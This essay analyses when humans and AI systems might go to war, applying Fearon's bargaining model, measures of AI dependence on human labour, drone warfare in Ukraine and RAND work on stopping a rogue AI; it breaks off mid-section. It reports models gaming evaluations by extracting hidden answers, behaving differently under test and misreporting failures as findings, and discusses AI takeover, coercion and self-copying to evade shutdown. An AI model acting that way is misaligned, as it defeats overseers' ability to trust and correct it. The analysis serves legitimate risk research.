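# Incentives for war between humans and AI systems as people become less useful in work and warfare

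## What would make humans and AI systems go to war?

War between humans and artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a hypothetical conflict in which the two sides use organised force against each other over resources or control. Scholars have begun to analyse it because AI systems now do much cognitive work that only people could do a few years ago, and machines are taking over parts of warfare too. If that continues, people will matter less as workers and soldiers. Some writers expect that an AI system with no use for people would have no reason left to keep the peace with them, while others expect that people without influence would no longer be worth attacking.

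*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein that *AI & Society* published in July 2025, applies to AI a theory that political scientists developed for states. The paper defines war broadly, as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that a party fights to achieve some goal. This definition excludes a factory robot killing a worker, and also a sudden, one-sided killing of people who could not resist, because the violence would not be sustained. A low chance of war therefore does not by itself mean that people are safe.

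In Goldstein's analysis, the AI side could be one superintelligent system acting alone, a swarm of identical but less powerful copies, or a union, corporation or government of different AI systems that act under some agreement. The AI systems would not need their own state, since most wars today are civil wars and AI systems inside an existing country could fight as guerrillas without much coordination. Goldstein also describes how they might learn to act together, first by going on strike at the companies that employ them, then by pooling research, and later by setting up their own police forces and taxes. The analysis covers only AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can predict what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly as much power as humanity.

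### Why their goals might conflict with people's

An AI system's goals are the outcomes it reliably acts to bring about. Aydin Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that having goals in this sense implies nothing about the system's inner life. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

Misalignment can arise because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They reward it for good behaviour during training, and its goals come out of that process. If the reward captures the developers' intention badly, the system may learn to earn it in a way nobody wanted. Even if the reward is sound, the system may learn the wrong goal, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, and the difference shows only when the system meets a new situation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum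 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that leading systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes a wrong goal harder to detect.

None of this requires hostility. Rendall and colleagues repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill because it is in the way, not out of malice toward the ants.

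The usual reason for expecting an AI system with an arbitrary goal to get in people's way is instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described such aims as tendencies that advanced systems will show unless designers counteract them. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, so a very intelligent system's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers and none after a shutdown, so it has a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, though it values neither for its own sake.

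Calculating pi is an insatiable goal, meaning that more resources are always useful for it. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can have the same effect. A system with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check and recheck that it had made 32. But this holds only if the extra checking doesn't require giving up anything the system cares about, and an attack on humanity would normally require giving up something.

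Wanting resources is thus not enough reason to fight for them. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that earlier writing on AI risk, including some of Carlsmith's own, moved too quickly from one to the other. An AI system deciding whether to seize power has to compare its best hostile option with its best peaceful one. The comparison depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what success would bring, what the system would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how good life is without the attempt. An employee who thinks about hacking the company payroll faces the same choice, and most employees don't do it. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had similarly argued that an AI system that is unsure of winning is less dangerous, both because it is less likely to succeed and because it has less motive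 to try. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, criticises attempts to prove formally that AI agents will seek power.

### The bargaining model

Political scientists have a standard way of making this calculation for two sides at once. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight when both know beforehand that war will bring losses. They should be able to find a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from fighting and spares both the losses.

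Fearon's model has two sides, A and B, who dispute a stock of resources of size 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, both in the same units as the resources. This makes war a costly lottery. The steps are short:

1. A's expected result from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − a, which comes to p − a. A will accept any peaceful share larger than that.
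2. B wins with probability 1 − p, so B's expected result is 1 − p − b.
3. If A's peaceful share is x, B keeps 1 − x. B prefers this to war as long as 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − b, which means that x must be smaller than p + b.
4. Any x between p − a and p + b therefore suits both sides better than war. Because a and b are positive, such a range always exists, and its width is a + b.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off.

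Goldstein uses a slightly different version in which war destroys a fraction of the resources and the winner takes the rest. If each side has a 0.5 chance of winning and war destroys 0.2 of the resources, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the resources, and humans the rest, is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. If the AI side's share is strictly between those limits, both sides do better than they would by fighting.

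Goldstein's preprint gives the range of possible bargains as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the upper limit is a misprint. That figure is what B expects from war, so it is the least B will accept, not the most A can get. A's share must lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). In the even case, the misprinted formula would reduce the range to the single point 0.4. If A's chance of winning is 0.3, it would allow A as much as 0.56 and leave B with 0.44, although B can expect 0.56 by fighting. The correct upper limit for A is 0.44. The width of the corrected range always equals d, the waste that a deal avoids.

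A deal that avoids war may still be a bad one for people. If AI systems owned nothing to begin with and had an even chance of winning, then in Goldstein's example they would expect to get 0.4 of everything by fighting, so people would have to hand over at least that much to keep the peace. Mohseni stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. For people, that can be less than they had before advanced AI existed.

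Fearon thinks the model's assumptions are undemanding for states. It assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the parties can divide the resources finely enough to reach a split inside the bargaining range. *Causes of War*, a survey of the field by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström (2024), lists further simplifications, including that each side acts as one and that a single war settles the matter for good.

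Several of these assumptions look weaker for AI systems. A coalition of different systems may not act as one. An AI system whose goal pays off only if it controls nearly everything would prefer an even chance of getting everything or nothing to a guaranteed half. Fearon doubts that many state leaders have had this preference. Shutdown also looks hard to divide, since a system is either running or it is not. Fearon replies that when something is hard to divide, the parties can usually bring money or other issues into the deal, or even draw lots. An AI system with many copies might well accept the shutdown of some in exchange for computing time for the rest. This reply seems good, but it holds only if the two sides can make a deal and keep it.

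In Fearon's account, rational bargaining breaks down for two main reasons. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each gains by bluffing about them. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Goldstein argues that both problems are unusually likely between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and may rise quickly, and because the two sides lack the shared reference points, such as borders and civilian status, that help human enemies limit a war.

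If no deal is possible, each side has to choose between cooperation and conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this choice as a single-round game. People either trust an AI system or try to shut it down first, and the system either cooperates or fights. Trust and cooperation are possible together if the system would do worse by fighting. If it would do at least as well by fighting, people have a strong incentive to strike first, and a system that expects the strike has more reason to fight. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem, in which both sides may want to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. The game leaves out offers and side payments, so it probably makes peace look more fragile than it is, but it does show the importance of what the AI system would lose by fighting.

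### What people can withhold and what they can destroy

People's leverage over an AI system is their power to make it worse off. Mohseni traces this leverage to two sources. The first is dependence, meaning how much of the system's output would disappear without the labour, chips and electricity that people supply, and the institutions that keep these coming. The second is the harm people could do if bargaining failed, for instance by wrecking data centres or hunting down copies of the system. People could lose one source of leverage and keep the other. If an AI system ran its own mines and chip factories, a strike would not harm it, but a missile attack might still do serious damage.

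An AI system's dependence on people and the damage people can do to it may both fall as AI systems become more capable. Dependence would end if AI could do all the work that people do and robots could build and maintain the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni measures damage relative to what the AI system can produce, so it falls unless people's capacity to do harm grows as fast as the system's output. For example, damage worth 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but a thousandth of an output of 10,000.

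Mohseni assumes these trends rather than deriving them. New tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case dependence need not end. But the assumption is reasonable to examine, and it matters in other models too. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a misaligned superintelligence that is greedy for resources decides whether to trade with people or steal from them. People do worse if they cannot impose credible sanctions, and worse still if they also cannot move to a rival system.

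Fearon's version of the model gives a first idea of what happens when people lose leverage. Suppose again that the odds are even and war has a cost of 0.1 to each side, so that the AI side's share can lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If people lose leverage and the AI side's cost falls to 0.01, its expected result from war rises to 0.49, and the range becomes 0.49 to 0.6. Peaceful deals still exist, because war still hurts people and they will give up some resources to avoid it. But the best deal people can hope for drops from 0.6 of the resources to 0.51.

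That calculation treats the gains from winning as fixed, but they may be shrinking too. Fearon notes that a and b measure the cost of war relative to what a side could gain by winning. If two states have little to win from each other, the relative cost is high even when neither expects much damage. Similarly, an attacker would gain little by defeating people who own little, control little and threaten nobody. The harm that people can do may therefore be trivial compared with an AI system's total output, but still more than the system would gain by attacking them.

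As AI systems come to depend less on people, and people become less able to harm them, the systems could lose their reason for peace or their reason for war. Bostrom warns of the first. A system that calculates pi will cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but if it ever expects more digits from destroying the human species, its behaviour will change at once. The writer Matthew Barnett argued in 2024, as Mohseni reports it, that an AI system that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them, since satisfying them takes few resources. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the system's goal is insatiable. Mohseni accepts that people lose nothing if an AI system can get what it wants without touching what they have, but a system with an insatiable goal would want what people have as well.

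In Goldstein's account, the bargaining model suits a wide middle range of AI capabilities, in which both sides can hurt each other. It does not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger. If the AI side has a 0.99 chance of winning and war would destroy 0.01 of the resources, the corrected formula gives it about 0.98 from fighting, and a bargain could leave people with between 0.01 and 0.02. A deal is still possible in theory, but a side that strong might not bother to negotiate over one or two per cent of the resources, or to seize it.

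## How much do AI systems still need people?

Depending on people gives an AI system a reason to stay at peace with them, but that reason lasts only as long as the dependence does. Debates about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has arrived do not settle how much AI systems still depend on people, because writers define the term differently. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, while other definitions cover only cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more concrete milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

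### Three thresholds

At the lowest threshold, AI systems do most cognitive tasks better than people. They could reach it while people still ran every mine, chip factory and power station.

Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, is harder to reach. A self-sufficient AI population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. Being able to run the industry is not enough, because if people were still running all the power stations when they died, an AI system able to run one might not get control of the machinery in time.

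The highest threshold is the point at which human help makes results worse. Cotra defines it in a later post on Planned Obsolescence, which asks how far the output of a sector would fall if all the people in it stopped working. In farming the answer is still 100%, because tractors and harvesters do not run a farm on their own. Cotra names three points on the way down from there:

- **Adequacy:** machines alone produce at least something, so the loss from removing people is below 100% for the first time.
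- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, since a human partner can only slow a strong chess program down.

Cotra applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems. Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficiency, but self-sufficiency requires lasting growth, not just some output.

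AI systems might be able to survive without people long before people stopped being useful to them. Suppose that AI systems and people together produce 100 units of computing power a year. Just past adequacy, the AI systems alone might produce 1 unit. They would outlive humanity but lose 99% of the output. If they could produce 75 units alone, they would still lose a quarter. They would lose nothing only at supremacy. This loss from removing people is almost the same quantity as dependence in Mohseni's analysis.

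Parity is a less helpful marker here. People and machines make each other more productive, so the losses from removing each need not add up to 100%. Removing the AI systems might reduce output by 95%, and removing the people might reduce it by 90%. That would count as parity, although the AI systems would still depend heavily on people.

### Cognitive work in late 2026

METR's best-known measurement expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The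 model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, though the model itself usually finishes much faster.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 455* that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. METR then began to run out of hard tasks, and in May it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts to cheat.

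*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, presents new results from a larger set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI systems can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

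Progress is less clear on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

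METR warns that a long time horizon does not mean an AI system can take over a job. The people it times are like new hires with no prior knowledge of the project, and an experienced employee would often be much quicker. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success.

In October, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That was not enough to hand over any of the tasks, because a manager would have rejected or returned the work on every one.

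A person would have to catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. Again, none met the standard for an employee.

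In freelance work, too, AI systems match professionals on a small but fast-growing share of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in about 16% of projects in July 2026. The figure was 2.5% the previous October, according to Import AI (2026).

People can still be needed even when AI gets much better at single tasks, because the slowest steps limit the whole process. Clark expects AI to expose these slow steps across the economy, especially where fast digital work has to wait for the physical world, as in drug trials.

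AI companies' own research is the most important case, because it could speed up everything else. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's coding agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

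The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that forecasters overestimate AI. Projections from benchmarks give an 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, that is 33 times as long as OpenAI finds in its own work with the same models. Naam's figures put OpenAI's horizon at only about 12 minutes. This is consistent with a 46% success rate on much longer tasks if length is not usually what makes an agent fail. In OpenAI's data, doubling the length of a task lowers success only from 46% to 35%. Agents must therefore fail at some short tasks too, which is why the horizon is only minutes long when 80% success is required.

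Reliability would matter more if no people were there to correct mistakes. If a task takes ten steps and each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 11% of the time. AI systems can improve these odds by checking and repeating their own work, but the experiment with the output limit shows that they may not recognise a failure.

AI has nearly reached the first threshold for work on a computer, but not yet for work in general. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, under a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out most jobs. Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it, though Cotra's best guess is that it would stop within weeks without people. Clark puts the chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the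 end of 2028 at more than 60%. A METR study this November suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but that is a measure of how much AI adds to people's work and doesn't show that AI could do the work without them.

### The physical chain

Even a perfect AI researcher needs electricity. Cotra writes that to keep running on hardware like today's, AI systems would have to maintain power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips into the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and the power stations to run them. Each of these steps depends on suppliers, who in turn need parts, fuel and transport.

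*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes many of the places where people still do the work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects that machines already do most routine tasks in chip factories. People are still needed there because machines break, and because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine running. In highly automated factories, someone still moves things between machines. A self-driving truck still needs someone to unload it. Mines need workers on site, and technicians climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to replace fibre-optic cables.

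Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of work involved, count how many steps people do and how many machines do, and track those numbers over time.

Automating most of each job might reduce the number of people AI systems need without making the systems less dependent on people. Suppose that 30 million people keep AI running today and machines take over 99% of the work. The remaining 300,000 people would still be needed at particular mines, factories and cable ducts. If production stops when any one of their tasks is left undone, AI systems would still depend entirely on people.

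Robots that can do many different physical jobs would remove this problem. Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. She suspects the main weakness is the software that controls them, in which case better AI would improve existing robots. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also need improvement. Robots dance well, since dancing is largely a matter of physics, but they have trouble picking up an object without crushing it. Human hands have a far better sense of touch, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack the sensors to collect the data a robot would need to learn such skill. Other sensors might make up for this, as lidar and radar do for the weaknesses of cameras in self-driving cars.

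Robots also have to last, because their working life affects how many are in use at once. Lee contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year. After ten doublings, they would make about 10 million a year and would have built about 20 million in total. If the robots last at least five years, nearly all would still be working, which is roughly the scale of the workforce Cotra has in mind. If each one wears out after a week, only about 200,000 would be working at any time.

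### How soon could AI systems manage alone?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, has a median estimate of 50 years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance it will never happen.

Lee's forecast comes largely from watching earlier robots. About ten years ago, software from the self-driving car company Waymo handled 99% of cases correctly. Progress from there to 99.99% proved very hard to predict, although it had looked possible to extrapolate. The technology now basically works, but Waymo still needs years to build cars and get permits. Six years before the debate, Lee also wrote that small delivery robots on pavements seemed about to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although Lee does not think they needed any major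 invention. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot that works as well as a person to the 100 million or more that would replace people.

AI systems may also need people for their tacit knowledge, the know-how that no one has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this know-how because it is profitable, and that AI systems may become good enough at learning to work out the rest through reading and trial and error. The tests at METR and Epoch support Lee for now, since models still do worst on tasks that depend on unwritten context and judgment. They are weaker evidence about 2036 because scores are rising fast.

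Cotra's first reply assumes that automation is profitable at every link in the supply chain, which Lee doubts. Replacing the staff of a chip factory would save their salaries but might not make the factory much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, and that automation would let the industry build more factories in more places. This is persuasive for chips but less so for a mine or a cable repair firm far up the chain, where a cheap special-purpose machine and one worker may remain better value for a long time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

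Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI systems could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might take decades. They disagree about how quickly an AI system far more intelligent than any person could invent radically new technology, and no current measurement settles the question. Without such a shortcut, Lee's argument about factories and repairs seems stronger to me on timing, because it holds even if AI systems become excellent at cognitive work.

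Cotra and Lee both name observations that would change their minds. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots made, and how much of the chip and power industries machines take over. If general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. A rapid increase in their number would suggest that Lee was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and few of the robots were humanoid, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra, by contrast, would also count growing automation by specialised machines as progress.

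### What an early attack would destroy

If AI systems killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would also destroy themselves. Power stations would run short of fuel and repairs, data centres would lose electricity, and there would be no replacements for failed chips. Bostrom's hypothetical system that calculates the digits of pi would soon stop, whereas it could have continued calculating if it had waited.

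This reason for restraint is weak if the system expects people to shut it down soon anyway, since it then has little future to lose. It also fails if the system can achieve its goal before the power goes out, or wrongly believes that it can manage alone. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are. An AI system with an insatiable goal would have good reason to be cautious then, because it would lose everything if it made a mistake and might lose little by waiting.

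Depending on people also does not prevent AI systems from taking over and leaving people alive. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical tasks for them, under coercion or by choice. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots could replace people, AI could run a society whose members wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, but doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough for such an arrangement, while Lee expects the number to be far higher, perhaps tens of millions.

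It matters how many people AI systems need. If they needed 10,000 specialists, they would have a reason to keep those specialists alive, along with the people who provided their food, housing and medical care. That need alone would not give them a reason to keep the other eight billion people alive.

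## How far have machines replaced soldiers?

An AI system that no longer needed people might still keep the peace because they could fight back. How much harm they could do depends partly on who controls the weapons. An AI system that attacked people today would face armies of human soldiers, but it might be able to take over armies made up mostly of machines. The war in Ukraine offers the best evidence of how far machines have replaced soldiers, because both sides use drones and ground robots in large numbers.

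### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

Drones now cause most of the casualties in the war in Ukraine. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that drones account for over 95% of strikes, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), but this doesn't measure casualties, because a strike may hit an empty vehicle or miss.

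The General Staff is counting its enemy's losses, and Ukrainian units have a reason to exaggerate because they earn points for verified hits, which they exchange for more drones and other equipment. The defence ministry says it has video of every drone hit and that specialists check the footage. Even if the exact share is wrong, drones have clearly changed how both armies fight. Rushton reports that the zone in which drones can kill now reaches 20 kilometres, and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults.

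On the ground, robots mostly carry things. Trucks can bring supplies only as far as depots in the rear. From there the loads go forward on pickups, then on motorcycles or other small vehicles, and finally on soldiers' backs. Enemy drones can attack at every stage. Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that robots took over the last and most dangerous part of this journey, in both directions. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. The army lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive.

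Ukraine's robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In November they completed 31,769, or about one every 80 seconds, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026). Growth has slowed, though. Missions rose by 26% between July and August, but the next 26% rise took three months.

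Some units now depend on ground robots for logistics. A battalion commander said the robots handled about 80% of the Third Army Corps' frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). They do far less of the fighting. Bidochko writes that combat accounts for only 2% of the ground robots' tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade.

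Robots have had more success in attacks when soldiers followed them. In Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near the town of Lyman between March and October 2026, ground robots broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry, according to The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026). The robots removed mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers in armoured trucks still had to drive in and hold the ground (Axe, *Armored assaults aren't dead*, 2026). The Third Army Corps claims the operation gained 277 square kilometres, while Axe's *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (2026) puts the gain at about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles).

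Ukraine has also tried attacking without soldiers. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones defeated the 28 ground robots it sent. In September, Fedorov launched a private initiative called the Army of Robots, which aims to carry out the first successful assault without infantry within twelve months. Farrell (2026) writes in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* that earlier assaults by robots alone drew a lot of attention, but nobody considered the ground taken until soldiers stood on it.

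### Who chooses the target?

None of this means that AI systems are running the war. A remotely piloted weapon has no crew on board, but a person steers it and decides what to attack. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it finds and attacks targets without further instructions. In mixed systems, a person picks the target and software follows it or helps to aim.

Farrell writes that Ukraine's ground robots are almost never autonomous. An operator usually steers them over the satellite internet service Starlink. In July, an uncrewed boat landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The robot carried a machine gun and what Bidochko calls an AI-assisted targeting system, but such a system can help a gunner aim while the gunner still decides whom to shoot.

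There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often software chooses the target, in the air or on the ground. The share of casualties caused by drones doesn't measure this, because it counts drones with human pilots as well as autonomous ones. Ukraine is pushing for more AI on the battlefield, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. A practical reason is that a drone that can find its own way to a target can keep going when jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

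Remote control keeps soldiers away from the front, but each robot still needs a pilot and other people to service, recharge and reload it. The November figure is equivalent to about 1,060 missions a day. If each mission took one pilot four hours, Ukraine would need about 530 pilots a day working eight-hour shifts, and three times as many if every mission took twelve hours, as one rescue near Pokrovsk did. It would also need mechanics and staff to prepare the loads. Armies will need far fewer people once software can do most of the steering well. If one person could then supervise ten robots, 53 pilots could handle the four-hour missions.

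Machines also wear out and get destroyed, so an army of robots needs factories to replace them. Ukrainian drones hit more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September, including over 500 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026). An AI system that seized a fleet of robots would soon lose them in heavy fighting unless it could also repair and replace them, and people still do much of that work.

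### What people could do to a hostile AI system

In a war, people could harm a hostile AI system by cutting the power to its data centres, bombing them, or fighting the machines it controlled. These attacks would be easiest while the system ran in a few known places. Companies already run their models in several data centres, and a system that expected an attack would have good reason to copy itself to more.

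Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has examined the harder case of a hostile AI system that has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three responses that a government could in principle carry out quickly and on its own:

- **An electromagnetic pulse:** a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a large area. The United States produced a powerful pulse in 1962 by exploding a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific.
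- **A global internet shutdown:** a government could interfere with the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. But the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that this may be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*.
- **Tool AI:** people could send specialised AI systems to find and fight the hostile one.

None of the three is reliable, and each could also do catastrophic damage to people, according to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

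The damage to people also makes the first two less useful as threats. Suppose that people hold resources worth 100 units, that a global shutdown would destroy 40 of them, and that it has an even chance of stopping the AI system. If it fails, the system takes everything. If the system is about to take everything, people can expect 30 units with the shutdown (half of 60) and nothing without it, so they should use it. But if the system demands only 10 units, they can keep 90 by giving in. The threat of a shutdown would therefore deter an all-out attack much better than a series of small demands.

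Some military writers think people would have no useful response to a hostile AI system. Ben Zweibelson, writing for Marine Corps University Press, treats cutting off its electricity as hope rather than strategy (Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*). This seems too quick, because Zweibelson assumes a system so far ahead of people that older strategies no longer apply to it, and doesn't examine how it would keep its power supply. As long as people run the power stations and repair the grid, an AI system has to win them over, coerce them or replace them to keep its electricity.

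Governments would also have to recognise what kind of attack they faced. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before recommending a response. In a real attack, the AI system could use that time to spread.

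Military automation has so far taken away little of people's power to resist. Human pilots control most of the machines in Ukraine, so an AI system that turned against people would not automatically have an army. But remote control has created a new weakness. An AI system good enough at hacking might take over a robot that its pilot steers over the internet, which it could not do to an infantryman. It could also cut the link. A unit that gets 80% of its supplies by robot would then run short of food and ammunition, even if all its soldiers were still willing to fight.

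If armies let software steer and aim their weapons, an AI system that controlled the software would gain those weapons as people lost them. In the bargaining model, this would raise the AI side's chance of winning and reduce its losses from fighting.

### Could an AI system kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone, which is a very different task from winning a war. Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It considered only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try, and examined three methods.

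Even if an AI system fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed would probably leave survivors. The warheads would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not contaminate all the usable farmland.

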